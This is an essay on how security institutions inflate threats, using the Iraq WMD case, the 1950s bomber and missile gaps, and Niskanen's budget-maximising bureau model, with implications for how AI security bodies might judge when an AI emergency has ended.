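# Threat inflation by security institutions and its implications for AI emergencies

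## What threat inflation is and why it matters for AI emergencies

Threat inflation means presenting a danger as larger or more urgent than the evidence supports. Political scientists use the term mostly for claims made by security institutions and by politicians who speak with their backing. Security institutions are bodies whose job is to detect, assess or counter dangers, such as intelligence agencies, military services and homeland security departments. The scholarship is largely American, and much of it followed the 2003 invasion of Iraq, which the US government justified by citing weapons that Iraq turned out not to have.

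Threat inflation now matters for artificial intelligence too. Some governments and companies have AI security bodies, which assess or contain dangers from advanced AI. Some philosophers propose that humanity postpone its largest moral choices until the world is safe from dangers on that scale. An AI emergency is a period in which authorities treat AI as dangerous enough to justify exceptional measures. Under this proposal, such a period might last as long as the bodies in charge of it say it does, so it would matter a good deal whether their claims are reliable.

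### What counts as inflation

Thrall and Cramer (2009) define threat inflation as an attempt by elites to create concern "beyond the scope and urgency that a disinterested analysis would justify". This definition, the usual starting point, comes from *American Foreign Policy and The Politics of Fear*, a collection of essays on the period after the attacks of 11 September 2001. A claim can exaggerate either scope or urgency, so someone who describes a real but distant danger as imminent has inflated it, even if he describes its size accurately.

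Thrall and Cramer admit that several of their own contributors find the definition imperfect. One difficulty is that the word "attempt" implies a purpose. For studying institutions, it is more useful to define threat inflation as presenting a danger, deliberately or not, as larger or more urgent than a disinterested reading of the evidence would justify.

A threat can be inflated without a false statement. A chapter from the Cato Institute, a Washington think tank whose writers favour a less interventionist foreign policy, describes a skier on a beginners' slope in New Hampshire who hears a warning about avalanches, complete with stories of deaths in the Canadian Rockies. Every word may be true, but the speaker has left out how unlikely an avalanche is in New Hampshire. Worst-case estimates, which describe the most dangerous plausible possibility rather than the most likely one, can mislead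 in the same way. They are a normal tool of military planning, but they inflate a threat when somebody presents them without their probability. The chapter concedes that exaggeration is rarely so blatant in national security. Every security institution has the job of warning about threats, which the chapter says makes exaggeration hard to tell from prudent warning.

### Error, bias and deliberate exaggeration

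A threat estimate is an institution's stated judgement of how large, likely or near a danger is. It can be inflated by honest error, unintended bias or deliberate exaggeration. In a 2011 review of Thrall and Cramer's book, the political scientist Sarah Kreps pointed out that scholars have found all three in the case of Iraq.

Of the contributors, Robert Jervis comes closest to concluding that the error was honest. Saddam Hussein had used chemical weapons against Iranians and Kurds, had tried for decades to build nuclear weapons, and had repeatedly obstructed sanctions and inspections. Jervis argues that this history made it plausible to read scattered, ambiguous evidence as a sign of active weapons programmes, and that almost everyone read it that way.

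The psychologist Daniel Kahneman and his co-author Jonathan Renshon put more weight on biases that favour hawkish conclusions. A well-known example is the fundamental attribution error, in which people tend to explain what others do by character and what they themselves do by circumstances. A government that sees a rival buying arms therefore infers hostility, while it regards its own purchases as self-defence. Such mistakes overstate the threat without anyone deciding to exaggerate, and they tend to persist because people use the beliefs they have already formed to interpret new information.

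Kaufmann (2004), in *Threat Inflation and the Failure of the Marketplace of Ideas*, argues that senior officials in the Bush administration deliberately exaggerated the threat from Iraq. He says they had already chosen their policy and picked intelligence for its political usefulness. He cites Paul Wolfowitz, then deputy secretary of defence, who said that the administration had settled on weapons of mass destruction because it was "the one issue that everyone could agree on". A clearer example is NSC 68, a secret policy paper drawn up by the Truman administration in 1950, which described the Soviet Union as a danger to civilisation itself. According to a Cato Institute history of threat inflation, Dean Acheson, the secretary of state who oversaw the paper, later explained that its purpose was to "bludgeon the mass mind of 'top government'", and that the administration had to make its case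 "clearer than truth". Acheson seems to have sincerely believed in the danger, but to have exaggerated it because he doubted that a plain account would move his colleagues.

The distinction affects which remedies will work. Better collection and analysis should reduce honest error, and training or outside review might reduce bias, but neither does much about officials who know what the evidence shows and say something else. The Cato chapter on the causes of inflation argues that analysts diagnose misperception too readily, partly because technical fixes threaten no powerful organisation and partly because dishonesty is hidden. The argument has some merit, but motive is very hard to establish. *Why Did the United States Invade Iraq?* (2023), a survey of the scholarship twenty years on, still finds scholars divided between those who think the administration mainly wanted to protect the country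 from Iraqi weapons and Iraqi links to terrorists and those who think it wanted to preserve and extend American dominance. If historians cannot agree on motive after two decades, someone reading a warning in the week it comes out is unlikely to do better, and will find it easier to test the claim than to judge the motive behind it.

### Two ways to test a claim

One can test a claim about a threat against the evidence available when it was made, or against what turned out to be true. People check the outcome first because it is usually easier to find out, but relying on it alone is misleading.

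A single false alarm, meaning a warning of a danger that does not arrive, is weak evidence of threat inflation. Suppose an agency reports a 10 per cent chance of a major attack in the coming year. If that estimate is exactly right, there is a 90 per cent chance that no attack comes. If the true risk is 1 per cent, so that the agency has inflated it tenfold, the chance of no attack is 99 per cent. One quiet year therefore hardly helps to tell the two cases apart. Many warnings taken together are more informative. If the agency gave thirty such warnings about separate dangers, the chance that none of the dangers arrived would be about 4 per cent if the risk was really 10 per cent each time, and about 74 per cent if it was 1 per cent.

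Outcomes can also be misleading evidence of whether a threat was inflated. An attack may make an official's prediction look sound even if the official had no good reason for it, and a warning may look inflated because it prompted precautions that prevented the danger. Outcomes are most useful when the claim is about a present fact that someone can later count, such as the number of Soviet missiles in the supposed missile gap of the late 1950s. Even then, a wrong estimate may have been reasonable given the evidence at the time.

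Judging whether a threat was inflated depends mostly on the evidence available at the time. For American threat estimates, a good record of that evidence is often a National Intelligence Estimate (NIE), the agreed written judgement of the US intelligence agencies on a question. The agencies' representatives negotiate the wording of its judgements from a common draft. An agency that cannot accept a judgement may record its dissent, traditionally in a footnote that names the agency and gives its reasons. The main text therefore shows what most of the agencies could agree on, and the footnotes show where people with access to the same secrets read the evidence differently. In the October 2002 NIE on Iraq, for instance, the State Department's intelligence bureau dissented from the majority's view that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear weapons programme.

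Kaufmann uses the same estimate to check the administration's public case. Officials portrayed Saddam as a madman whom no threat of retaliation could deter, but the agencies had concluded that he was unlikely to launch an unprovoked attack on the United States with weapons of mass destruction. The public claim went well beyond the evidence of the time. Kaufmann's case is weaker on whether the weapons programmes existed at all. He says the errors did not come from the intelligence agencies, but the agencies called their estimate *Iraq's Continuing Programs for Weapons of Mass Destruction*, a title that presupposes the programmes existed. Jervis's account fits that part of the story better.

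Kaufmann also offers four marks by which to recognise inflation without waiting for the outcome:

- claims outside the range that disinterested experts would regard as plausible;
- worst-case assertions on a whole series of questions that have little to do with one another;
- a double standard that accepts alarming intelligence more easily than reassuring intelligence;
- circular reasoning, as when officials inferred Iraq's weapons from Saddam's hostile intentions and his intentions from the weapons.

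The mark about worst-case assertions is the most interesting, because an outsider can apply it without access to secrets. Honest errors on unrelated questions should be a mix of too high and too low. If each of four errors were equally likely to be either, all four would be too high only one time in sixteen. A run of overestimates is therefore a sign that something other than disinterested analysis influenced them. It isn't proof of lying, because a planner who sincerely believes in preparing for the worst would produce the same pattern.

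Thrall and Cramer report that some scholars doubt even the evidence available at the time can settle much. These scholars think a threat can always be interpreted in many ways, and that it is mostly impossible to know which interpretations were plausible at a given moment. This seems too pessimistic when there is an agreed estimate with recorded dissents. It is more convincing for new dangers, on which no body of disinterested experts has formed.

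### Four families of explanation

Thrall and Cramer sort the explanations of threat inflation into four families:

- Realists point to real uncertainty between states: leaders cannot be sure of a rival's intentions or future strength, so they plan for the worst and often overestimate.
- Explanations from domestic politics start with the electoral, bureaucratic, personal or material gains that politicians and agencies can make by promoting a threat.
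- Psychological explanations trace the error to the ways in which people process information, such as the attribution error described above.
- Constructivists, who study how societies build shared meanings, argue that national identity, norms and history shape what a country regards as a threat in the first place.

Most scholars accept that several of these causes operate together, but they disagree about how much each one matters, and this affects which remedies they favor. Many realists think better intelligence can reduce threat inflation somewhat but cannot eliminate it. If agency incentives are the main cause, however, changing those incentives may help.

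The literature is also biased, because scholars who set out to explain threat inflation choose cases in which it happened, above all Iraq. Kreps warned that inferences from Iraq alone may lead people to expect inflation more often than it occurs. Governments also underestimate dangers, as several European governments did with Hitler. A theory that institutions always exaggerate would have trouble explaining missed warnings, which are failures to warn of a danger that does arrive.

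### Existential security and the long reflection

This old problem matters for AI because of proposals by two philosophers, Toby Ord and William MacAskill. In *The Precipice* (2020), Ord defines an existential risk as one that threatens to destroy humanity's long-term potential through extinction, a collapse with no recovery, or a permanent dystopia. He puts the risk at about one in six for this century, compared with one in a hundred for the twentieth. He proposes that humanity first reach existential security, then hold a long reflection, and then achieve its potential.

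Existential security is a lasting condition in which existential risk "is low and stays low". *What is existential security?*, a summary on the Effective Altruism Forum, gathers Ord's main passages on the idea. The condition involves escaping the immediate dangers and building safeguards that keep later ones small. It does not require zero risk, which Ord considers impossible, but a low and constant risk is not enough. At 1 per cent per century, humanity would last another hundred centuries on average. If the risk instead fell by a tenth each century (1 per cent, 0.9, 0.81, and so on), the risks over all future time would add up to about 10 per cent, leaving a more than 90 per cent chance of never suffering an existential catastrophe.

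Ord proposes that once security is in place, humanity should enter a long reflection, a period in which people work out what is of value before they make irreversible choices, such as how to use the resources of the wider universe. Ord suggests centuries or more. MacAskill has mentioned a million years, according to *Long reflection*, an entry in the same forum's reference pages. MacAskill also appears to set a stricter condition for starting. Stocker (2020), in *Reflecting on the Long Reflection*, quotes him as placing the period after existential or extinction risks have fallen to "basically zero".

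Critics, including Stocker and the economist Robin Hanson, object that the phases cannot be separated. They argue that reducing existential risk that far would itself require large, irreversible decisions about global government, space settlement or altering human minds, and the reflection is meant to address these same decisions. This is a serious difficulty, and it would remain even if every security institution were honest.

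It is also hard to know when the first phase has ended, because nobody can confirm existential security by waiting to see whether a catastrophe happens. A century without catastrophe has a probability of 99 per cent if the risk is 1 per cent, and 99.9 per cent if the risk is ten times smaller. The outcome test is already weak for a yearly warning of attack. It is close to useless here, and there will be no long run of comparable cases to combine. Any judgement that the first phase has ended therefore has to rest on somebody's estimate of the risk.

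For AI, that estimate would probably come from AI security bodies or depend heavily on their reports, and those bodies owe at least part of their funding and authority to the danger. If reflection has to wait for safety, and the people who judge safety benefit from danger, the reflection may never begin. The Cato chapter on the causes of inflation argues that interests tied to a threat outlast it, and may promote it harder once its disappearance puts them at risk. AI security bodies could do this without lying, because sincere officials who plan for the worst could report for generations that the world is not quite safe yet. This worry assumes that such bodies gain more from alarm than from calm, that outsiders cannot check them, and that their verdict decides the matter. Any of these assumptions may be false. The danger may also be real throughout, in which case refusing to declare safety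 would be correct, but outsiders would have great trouble telling that refusal from an unjustified one.

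## The bomber gap and the missile gap

In the second half of the 1950s, many Americans wrongly believed that the Soviet Union was about to overtake the United States, first in long-range bombers and then in intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs), which can carry nuclear warheads. The two scares are good tests of the explanations for threat inflation because the US government has since declassified many of the estimates and the dissents from them, and analysts could eventually count the weapons.

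### The bomber gap

In the spring of 1954, American air attachés in Moscow watched a rehearsal for the May Day air show. They saw between twelve and twenty Bisons, a new jet bomber that might have the range to reach the United States. Air Force intelligence reasoned that if so many were flying at once, the factory had probably built between 25 and 40. At a display on 13 July 1955, the attachés counted 28, and the analysts again assumed that about twice as many existed. Bird and Bird's CIA collection, *Penetrating the Iron Curtain*, reprints the journalist Fred Kaplan's account of these events. The Cold War Museum says that the Soviets flew the same bombers past the spectators several times, but Kaplan notes only that some analysts came to suspect this years later and that nobody has confirmed it.

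The analysts predicted how many bombers there would be in five years by estimating how many the factory could build. All the Bisons came from one plant in Moscow, and the analysts worked out its floor space from photographs that German aircraft had taken during the Second World War. They assumed that the plant ran two shifts, built bombers in batches of ten and became more efficient at the rate American manufacturers did. They also assumed that the Soviets would soon open a second plant. On these assumptions, the Soviet Union could have about 500 intercontinental bombers by the early 1960s.

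That figure matched what the analysts believed the Soviet Union needed. They assumed that Soviet leaders wanted to be able to attack a long list of American bases and cities, and American targeting studies suggested that this would take about 500 bombers. Kaplan argues that this assumed requirement shaped the analysts' other assumptions. The assumed batch size of ten was the number the plant had to build for the Soviets to have 500 bombers in time. If he is right, the analysts were reasoning in a circle, because they partly derived the production figures from the assumed Soviet aim and then treated those figures as confirmation of it.

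Raymond Garthoff, who once worked on such estimates at the CIA, writes in *Estimating Soviet Military Intentions and Capabilities* that the agencies projected a still higher total of 700 to 800 heavy bombers in the years 1955 to 1957. The Soviet Union never fielded more than 150, plus about 50 fitted out as tankers to refuel other aircraft in flight. The tanker estimate was even further off. In 1954 the agencies expected as many as 850 tankers by 1959, although the Soviet air force had no experience of aerial refuelling. It never acquired more than about 70. The CIA at first accepted the US Air Force's projections. It had no charter to do its own military analysis, and the Air Force supplied nearly all the data.

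Photographs from the U-2, a CIA aircraft that flew at about 80,000 feet, helped correct the bomber estimate. The Air Force had claimed that the Soviets already had almost 100 Bisons. Between 20 June and 10 July 1956, U-2s made eight flights beyond the Iron Curtain, five of them over the Soviet Union, and a CIA history in the Cande Museum's *The End of the Bomber Gap* reports that the photographs proved the claim wrong. The Cold War Museum adds that the cameras found no Bisons at any of the nine long-range bomber bases they covered, but that this did not mean the Soviets had stopped producing bombers. The photographs could not settle a projection for 1960, which depended on how many bombers the factory would go on to build.

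The rest of the correction came from CIA economists under Edward Proctor. Their official task was to estimate Soviet military spending, which gave them a reason to ask for data on bombers. In photographs that the attachés had taken near the plant, they found tail numbers ending in 10 to 14, 20 to 24 and 30 to 34, but none ending in 15 to 19 or 25 to 29. Other markings gave the date of manufacture. About as much time had passed between bombers numbered 22 and 24 as between those numbered 24 and 31, so the factory could hardly have built the missing ones. It was making bombers in batches of five and skipping the next five numbers, so the estimate was about double the correct figure.

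The Air Force replied that the sample was too small to outweigh the floor space, the air show and the other evidence that pointed to ten. This objection was reasonable on its face, but it relied mostly on assumptions. By 1957 Proctor's group and several of the staff who had drafted the official estimate were sure it was wrong, but it remained in place until that autumn. According to Kaplan, the agencies dropped the high bomber numbers only when Soviet rockets gave them another way to maintain their belief about Soviet aims. They could now say that the Soviets still wanted a force able to destroy American bases but had decided to build it with missiles.

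### Five hundred missiles

Garthoff notes that between October 1954 and March 1957 the agencies expected the first operational Soviet ICBMs in 1960 or 1961, which was close to the truth. In August 1957 the Soviet Union tested an ICBM, and in October it used the same type of rocket to launch Sputnik, the first artificial satellite. In December the agencies estimated that the Soviet Union could have 100 ICBMs in place by mid-1959 and up to 500 by mid-1961, but in 1961 it had four.

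American radar and listening posts tracked the tests, so the agencies had good evidence that the missile flew, but they had almost none that the Soviets were building it in quantity. Kaplan thinks that Air Force intelligence just changed the word "bombers" to "ICBMs" and kept the old figure of 500. Howard Stoertz, who in 1956 joined the staff that drafted the estimates, gave a different account in an interview held by the American Archive of Public Broadcasting, *War and Peace in the Nuclear Age; Interview with Howard Stoertz, 1986*. He said that the estimators had arbitrarily picked round numbers such as 100 and 500, and then asked how soon the Soviets could reach them.

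On either account, the figure of 500 missiles was not based on evidence about Soviet factories. If Stoertz is right, it was a worst-case estimate of the earliest date by which the Soviets could have a very large force. That may have been a reasonable thing to estimate in the month after Sputnik, but readers who wanted to know how many missiles the Soviets would have in 1961 were likely to take 500 as the answer. At the time, the United States planned to have only 65 Atlas missiles ready by 1961. The fear was that a Soviet surprise attack could destroy the bases of the Strategic Air Command, the Air Force's nuclear bomber force, and leave the country unable to retaliate. The estimators thought about 100 missiles would be enough for that, so even a large cut in the projection would have left an alarming number.

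Soviet leaders encouraged the mistake. The Soviet premier, Nikita Khrushchev, was bluffing when he announced in February 1959 that his country had organised mass production of ICBMs, but CIA analysts accepted the claim as fact that June. In a panel discussion recorded in the John F. Kennedy Presidential Library and Museum's *50th Anniversary of the Missile Gap Controversy*, the historian Timothy Naftali said Russian records show that Soviet leaders knew they were behind and feared an American attack. The historian John Prados added that the Soviets had a spy in the Pentagon with access to the American estimates, so Khrushchev could learn what the Americans already believed.

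### Absence of evidence

The Soviets tested ICBMs more slowly than a crash programme would have required. By August 1958 they had fired only six, and a long pause followed. Analysts at the CIA, in the Army and in the Navy took the pause as a sign of technical trouble, while the Air Force thought testing had gone so well that the Soviets were now deploying the missile. A panel of outside missile experts led by Laurence Hyland of Hughes Aircraft had expected 30 to 40 tests by August 1959. It learned that month that there had been 25, and concluded that the pace was "deliberate". The CIA had also begun to appreciate how much work it takes to build launchers and train crews, in addition to building the missiles.

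The agencies therefore lowered their estimate in February 1960. They now counted missiles on launchers and projected 140 to 200 of them by mid-1961, assuming the output of one factory for the low figure and two for the high. This was still 35 to 50 times too high, for a date only sixteen months away. In a way, the error was more serious than the figure of 500, because the agencies meant the new range as the *probable* size of the Soviet programme.

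The estimators had not found a single operational launch site when they made this estimate. Stoertz explained their reasoning in a paper of November 1968, which is in the file the agency released as CIA's *History of the "Missile Gap"* (1970). They had concluded that the absence of firm evidence of deployment "could not be interpreted to mean absence of deployment". American intelligence could not watch the vast areas where the Soviets might have put missiles, so it would have been rash to conclude that there were none.

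How far the rule holds depends on the size of what is being searched for. Suppose a search covers a tenth of a country. If the country has one missile site in a random place, the search will miss it nine times out of ten. If it has twenty sites scattered independently, the chance of missing all of them is only about 12 per cent. Real sites are not scattered at random, and governments hide them, so the true chance of missing them all would have been higher. Still, finding nothing was much better evidence against a large programme, which was what people feared, than against a small one.

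Some of the CIA's own analysts saw this in 1960. Roland Inlow, head of the agency's missile branch, estimated from American experience that a force of 500 would take up to 500,000 construction workers and numerous factories, according to a once-classified history by Leonard Parkinson and Logan Potter that is also in the Bird and Bird collection. Gaps in the photography could explain why nobody had seen a launcher, but not why there was no sign of an effort on that scale. In April 1960 a working group from several agencies finished reviewing about 95 suspected launch sites. It confirmed only the known test range, rated none of the others as probable and four as possible, and found the evidence for most of the rest doubtful or negative.

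In February 1961, Sherman Kent, who chaired the board responsible for the estimates, tried to explain why they included numbers at all. His explanation is in a draft for briefings to Congress, which he never published and which is in the same file as Stoertz's paper. Kent called the evidence on production and deployment "fragmentary and equivocal" and wrote that the estimators would have preferred to give no numbers. With a less important weapon they could have waited for better evidence, but the ICBM was such a grave threat that they felt they had no choice. This is understandable, since military planners needed some figure to work with. But a reader who saw the numbers without Kent's explanation would probably have assumed that the estimators gave them because the evidence was strong, rather than because the threat was serious.

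### How the estimate collapsed

The U-2 had helped to end the bomber gap, and the National Museum of the U.S. Air Force's *U-2 Mission* credits it with helping to dispel the missile gap too. The second claim is only partly right. The aircraft photographed the test ranges well, but it could not search a country as large as the Soviet Union, and President Eisenhower stopped the flights for sixteen months at the height of the controversy. On 1 May 1960 the Soviets shot down a U-2 on its way to photograph several suspected missile sites, including Plesetsk in northern Russia, where they were in fact building launchers. The shootdown ended the flights over the Soviet Union.

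Satellites took over in August 1960, when the CIA recovered the first usable film from Corona, its secret photographic satellite programme. That one mission covered more Soviet territory than all 24 U-2 flights together. The pictures were less sharp, but coverage mattered more than detail because analysts had to check the places where launchers might have been and find them empty to show that the Soviets did not have hundreds. They also had to be able to tell whether a place was empty. During 1961 they established that operational launchers closely resembled those at the test range, which made it much less likely that they were overlooking an unfamiliar kind.

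Other sources supported this conclusion. Oleg Penkovsky, a Soviet colonel spying for the CIA and the British, reported in May 1961 that the missile gap was a hoax and that the ICBM force hardly existed. American analysts also learned that the Soviets were testing a smaller missile, which used a fuel that could remain in its tanks. The first missile, the SS-6, needed supercooled fuel and enormous support facilities, so it made sense to deploy only a handful and wait for the new one. The estimators had taken continued testing of the SS-6 as evidence that the Soviets would deploy it widely, and had not allowed for the Soviets testing it and deciding against it.

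Even so, in June 1961 the agencies still put the existing force at 50 to 100 launchers. On 21 September they cut this to between 10 and 25, which was still too high, and said that the force would not grow much in the coming months.

The Air Force also dissented from the September estimate. Kaplan describes briefings in which Strategic Air Command officers argued that the Soviets were hiding missiles in barn silos and medieval monasteries. Finding no missiles in the photographs did not count against this claim, because a well-hidden missile would look the same as one that did not exist. According to Stoertz, knowledge of how much fuelling, maintenance and checking equipment a working missile needs nearby eventually counted against it.

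### What the spread between agencies shows

In the crisis atmosphere of late 1957, the agencies more or less agreed. By August 1960 they could not agree on a single projection, and their joint estimate carried 36 dissenting footnotes. Parkinson and Potter, who wrote for the CIA, say these footnotes supported the short-term interests of the services. The table gives the main positions in that estimate and in the one of June 1961.

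| Soviet ICBMs deployed | Mid-1963, as estimated in August 1960 | Mid-1961, as estimated in June 1961 | Mid-1963, as estimated in June 1961 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Air Force | 700 | at least 120 | 550 |
| State Department (with the Joint Staff in 1960) | 400–700 | 75–125 | 200–450 |
| CIA | 400 | 50–100 | 150–300 |
| Army and Navy | 200 | "a few" | 100–200 |
| Actual launchers | 91 | 4 | 91 |

The usual explanation is that each agency saw what it wanted to see. The Air Force wanted more bombers and missiles, which a large Soviet force would justify, and the Army and Navy were competing with it for money. The CIA had no weapons to buy, and its estimates fell in the middle. The order of the agencies' estimates fits these interests and held from one estimate to the next, so budgets very likely had some influence.

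But self-interest explains less of the error than this suggests. The CIA had no stake in the missile budget, yet its 1960 forecast for mid-1963 was too high by 309 missiles, about half the Air Force's excess of 609. The State Department had no stake either, and its figures were closer to the Air Force's than the CIA's were. Even the Army and Navy expected more than twice the true number. And for mid-1961, the year people were most worried about, the Air Force's forecast was not unusually high. Its figure in the February 1960 estimate was 185, within the range of 140 to 200 that the other agencies accepted.

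Stoertz rejected the charge of self-interest altogether. He had known some of the officers, and in the 1986 interview he said that most of them believed their own analysis. An officer who had spent his career in the Strategic Air Command thought it sensible for a great power to build a large strike force, and so expected the Soviets to build one. Stoertz conceded that the Air Force held on to its estimate for too long. His account is plausible, but institutional interest can still influence estimates through promotions. A service that exists to fly bombers will tend to promote people who believe in bombers, and they can then exaggerate the threat while sincerely believing their own estimates.

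It is also easy to find an interest that explains an estimate after seeing the estimate. The Navy was about to deploy Polaris, a submarine-launched missile that a Soviet first strike could hardly reach. A large Soviet force that threatened land bases would have been a strong argument for Polaris, so people could easily have attributed a high estimate from Navy intelligence to its budget too. The CIA also had an interest. Prados told the John F. Kennedy Presidential Library and Museum panel that the agency was trying to establish itself in military analysis, which the services regarded as their own responsibility. That interest may have helped the CIA's analysis, since the agency could establish itself by showing that the Air Force was wrong.

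Suspicion of self-interest also did harm. According to Kaplan, few people at the CIA or in the Air Force took the Army and Navy figures seriously, partly because those services had an obvious reason to play down the Soviet threat. The head of naval intelligence also had a poor record, having refused for years to believe that the Soviets had an atomic bomb. The officials closest to the truth therefore had the least credibility, and the others' doubts about them were understandable.

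Comparing American estimates with British ones helps separate interest from other causes. Between 1957 and 1961, British intelligence had very similar, possibly identical, raw information on Soviet missiles, but estimated the ICBM programme more accurately. The difference seems to have come mainly from the assumptions that analysts in each country brought to the evidence. This suggests that thin information alone does not explain the high American numbers. British analysts were not necessarily better in general, because for most of this period their estimates of medium- and intermediate-range missiles, which could reach Britain, were relatively poor.

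Judged by the evidence available at the time, the missile gap estimates seem reasonable for 1957, but by 1960 they were inflated. CIA's *What was the Missile Gap?* calls the estimates "reasonable, although erroneous". Garthoff is nearly as lenient. He accuses only the Air Force of bad analysis, and otherwise blames missing information and a habit of leaning towards the worst case, which estimators thought more prudent. Both accounts are too generous about 1960. By then the test programme was slow, the working group had found no launchers outside the test range, and two services had reached much lower figures from the same evidence. A disinterested reader of that evidence would at least have given a range that reached down towards zero.

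### The gap in American politics

Stoertz wrote his 1968 paper for the director of the CIA to use with the incoming Nixon administration. It opens by defending the agencies, whose estimates, he wrote, "contributed to the 'missile gap' crisis, but they did not cause it". He blamed the shock of the Soviet launches and public comparisons between estimated Soviet forces and planned American ones. The agencies made no such comparisons and did not publish their figures.

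This is true, but it understates the agencies' responsibility. A gap is the difference between two numbers, and the agencies supplied the one that was badly wrong. Stoertz acknowledged that both critics and defenders of the administration drew on the general thrust of the estimates, and sometimes on specific conclusions. His account of what happened to the numbers afterwards is more persuasive. Air Force officials leaked theirs, which were the highest, and the columnist Joseph Alsop built a campaign on leaked estimates. The Arms Control Association's *The Missile Gap Myth and Its Progeny* notes that when an estimate gives a range, people with a political purpose can pick whichever end suits them.

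Stuart Symington, a Democratic senator who had been secretary of the Air Force and hoped to run for president, took up the issue in 1958. His informant was Thomas Lanphier, a former aide who now worked for Convair, the maker of the Atlas missile. In August they told Allen Dulles, the director of the CIA, that his staff were hiding Soviet missile tests from him. Lanphier had noticed a real inconsistency. In Convair's experience a missile needed at least twenty tests before it was ready, so the six known Soviet tests were too few to support the forecast of 100 deployed missiles within a year or two. He inferred that there must have been more tests, but in fact the forecast was wrong. A committee under an Air Force colonel searched for more tests, found none, and suggested that Lanphier's sources had been counting shorter-range missiles.

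When the administration lowered its estimate in early 1960, its critics treated the correction as a trick. Thomas Gates, the new secretary of defence, had explained the change badly. He told Congress that there was no gap because intelligence now looked at what the Soviets intended to do rather than what they could do. Alsop accused the administration of trying to read the Russian mind, and Symington said, as Stoertz recalled it, that somebody had cooked the intelligence books to balance the budget. At a hostile Senate hearing on 29 January, Dulles insisted, largely correctly but to little effect, that the change came from new evidence.

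John F. Kennedy used the missile gap in his 1958 campaign for re-election to the Senate and again when he ran for president in 1960. He said the country was losing the race, and he blamed "complacent miscalculations" and "penny-pinching budget cutbacks". He was more guarded about the details. He said that he wanted to avoid conflicting claims about dates and numbers, and that if the country had to err, it should "err on the side of security". RealClearHistory's *Blame Bad Numbers for ICBM Scare* (2021) says that the supposed gap influenced the election. Kennedy won so narrowly that almost anything might have made the difference, so it is hard to show that the missile gap did.

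Eisenhower had good reasons for doubt. He had asked an aide, Andrew Goodpaster, to find out what had become of the bomber gap, and Goodpaster traced it to failed assumptions about production, including the second factory that the Soviets never built. Eisenhower had also seen the U-2's photographs, but nobody in Congress knew that the aircraft existed. When Symington came to warn him in August 1958 that the CIA was misleading him, he could only reply that the senator's sources did not know everything. Saying more would have told the Soviets how the United States was watching them, and might have forced them to respond to overflights that they had so far protested only in private. Because he did not explain his doubts, his critics decided that he was either lying or a fool.

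Secrecy was only part of Eisenhower's difficulty. He could not have settled the argument by publishing the official estimate, because it also overstated the Soviet missile force. At the time of the election, the agencies still projected 140 to 200 Soviet launchers for mid-1961, far more than the 65 Atlas missiles in the American plan of 1957. Eisenhower had good reason to suspect that the estimate was too high, since the earlier bomber estimate had been wrong and the U-2 photographs showed no launchers, but the photographs covered too little of the country to prove it. Even if he had fully disclosed the U-2 flights, Symington could still have said that the missiles were somewhere else. Most of the photographs that could have answered Symington came in 1961, after Eisenhower had left office.

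Kennedy's administration dropped the claim of a missile gap within a year. In a conversation that Kennedy secretly taped, his secretary of defence, Robert McNamara, called the gap a myth created by "emotionally guided but nonetheless patriotic individuals in the Pentagon", and Kennedy joked that he was one of those who had spread it. McNamara's deputy made clear in a public speech that the United States was ahead. The American build-up continued anyway. According to Naftali at the John F. Kennedy Presidential Library and Museum panel, Kennedy asked McNamara why they still had to buy so many missiles when the Soviets had fewer than anyone had thought. The answer was political, because nobody wanted to risk the Soviets starting a large programme the next day and being ahead in four years. The United States went on to build about 1,000 ICBMs.

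## How budgets and missions reward a larger threat

Budgets very likely influenced the Air Force's missile estimates, though it is hard to say how much. An economic model of bureaucracy shows more precisely what must be true for an agency to benefit from a larger threat.

### The budget-maximising bureau

Niskanen (1968), in *The Peculiar Economics of Bureaucracy*, assumed that the head of a government agency tries to get the largest possible budget. He argued that salary, reputation, power, patronage and ease of management all rise with the budget. Even an official who cares mainly about the public interest will usually want more money to pursue it. Niskanen also assumed that an agency offers its sponsor, usually a legislature, a whole programme for a lump sum. The sponsor can accept or reject the offer, but cannot buy a little less at the same price per unit. Niskanen worked at the Institute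 for Defense Analyses, which does research for the Pentagon. He named the Department of Defense as an example of a "pure" bureau because, unlike the Post Office, it sells none of its output.

*Bureaucrats, Legislators, and the Size of Government* (Miller and Moe, 1983) restates the model in simple algebra. Suppose the sponsor will pay at most aQ − bQ² for a quantity Q of protection, and each unit costs c. The value of an extra unit is a when there is no protection yet, and b determines how quickly that value falls as protection grows. An extra unit is worth buying as long as the value it adds, a − 2bQ, is more than c, so the efficient quantity is (a − c)/(2b). A bureau that wants the largest budget will expand until the total cost equals the most the sponsor would pay. That happens at (a − c)/b, twice the efficient quantity.

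A sponsor that believes it is in more danger will value protection more, so a more alarming threat estimate raises a. The table uses illustrative numbers to show what happens when a rises from 10 to 12, with b at 1 and c at 6.

| | a = 10 | a = 12 |
|---|---|---|
| Efficient quantity | 2 | 3 |
| Cost of the efficient quantity | 12 | 18 |
| Quantity the bureau supplies | 4 | 6 |
| Budget the bureau obtains | 24 | 36 |

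A rise of 20 per cent in the value of protection increases the bureau's budget by 50 per cent. If the danger really has grown, some of that increase is justified, since the efficient quantity also rises. But if the danger has not changed and the bureau has exaggerated it, the sponsor pays 36 for six units that are worth only 24 to it. Before the exaggeration, it broke even, paying 24 for four units worth 24.

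The formula for the bureau's output holds only if protection is fairly expensive, with c at least half of a. If each unit costs 4 instead of 6, the bureau stops at five units when a is 10, because a sixth would reduce the total the sponsor is willing to pay. It receives 25 for work that costs 20 and can waste the other 5, for example on unnecessary staff. If a then rises to 12, the budget rises to 36 but the cost rises only to 24, so most of the extra money is slack. Such a bureau gains a great deal from a larger threat and has little reason to look for savings.

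Niskanen also expected bureaucrats to spend a significant part of their time trying to increase demand for what they produce, with help from their suppliers. He thought they would benefit from citing a military "requirement" that the country must meet regardless of cost, since a sponsor who accepts this will stop asking whether the next unit is worth its price. American analysts attributed a similar requirement to the enemy when they assumed the Soviets needed 500 bombers.

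### What the sponsor can find out

The sponsor in Niskanen's model is oddly passive. Miller and Moe point out that it tells the bureau the most it would pay for each level of output and then lets the bureau choose, although in practice the legislature makes the final decision. Conybeare similarly objects in *Bureaucracy, Monopoly, and Competition* that Niskanen's result holds only if the bureau can practise perfect price discrimination, which means charging the sponsor the full value of each successive unit.

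Miller and Moe therefore gave the legislature an active role. In one version of their model, a committee keeps its valuation secret, makes the bureau state its costs first, and then decides how much to buy at a price per unit. A bureau that wants the largest budget does best by reporting its true costs, because it does not know how far it could safely overstate them. The committee then buys the efficient quantity. With the numbers in the table, it would pay 12 for two units, instead of 24 for four.

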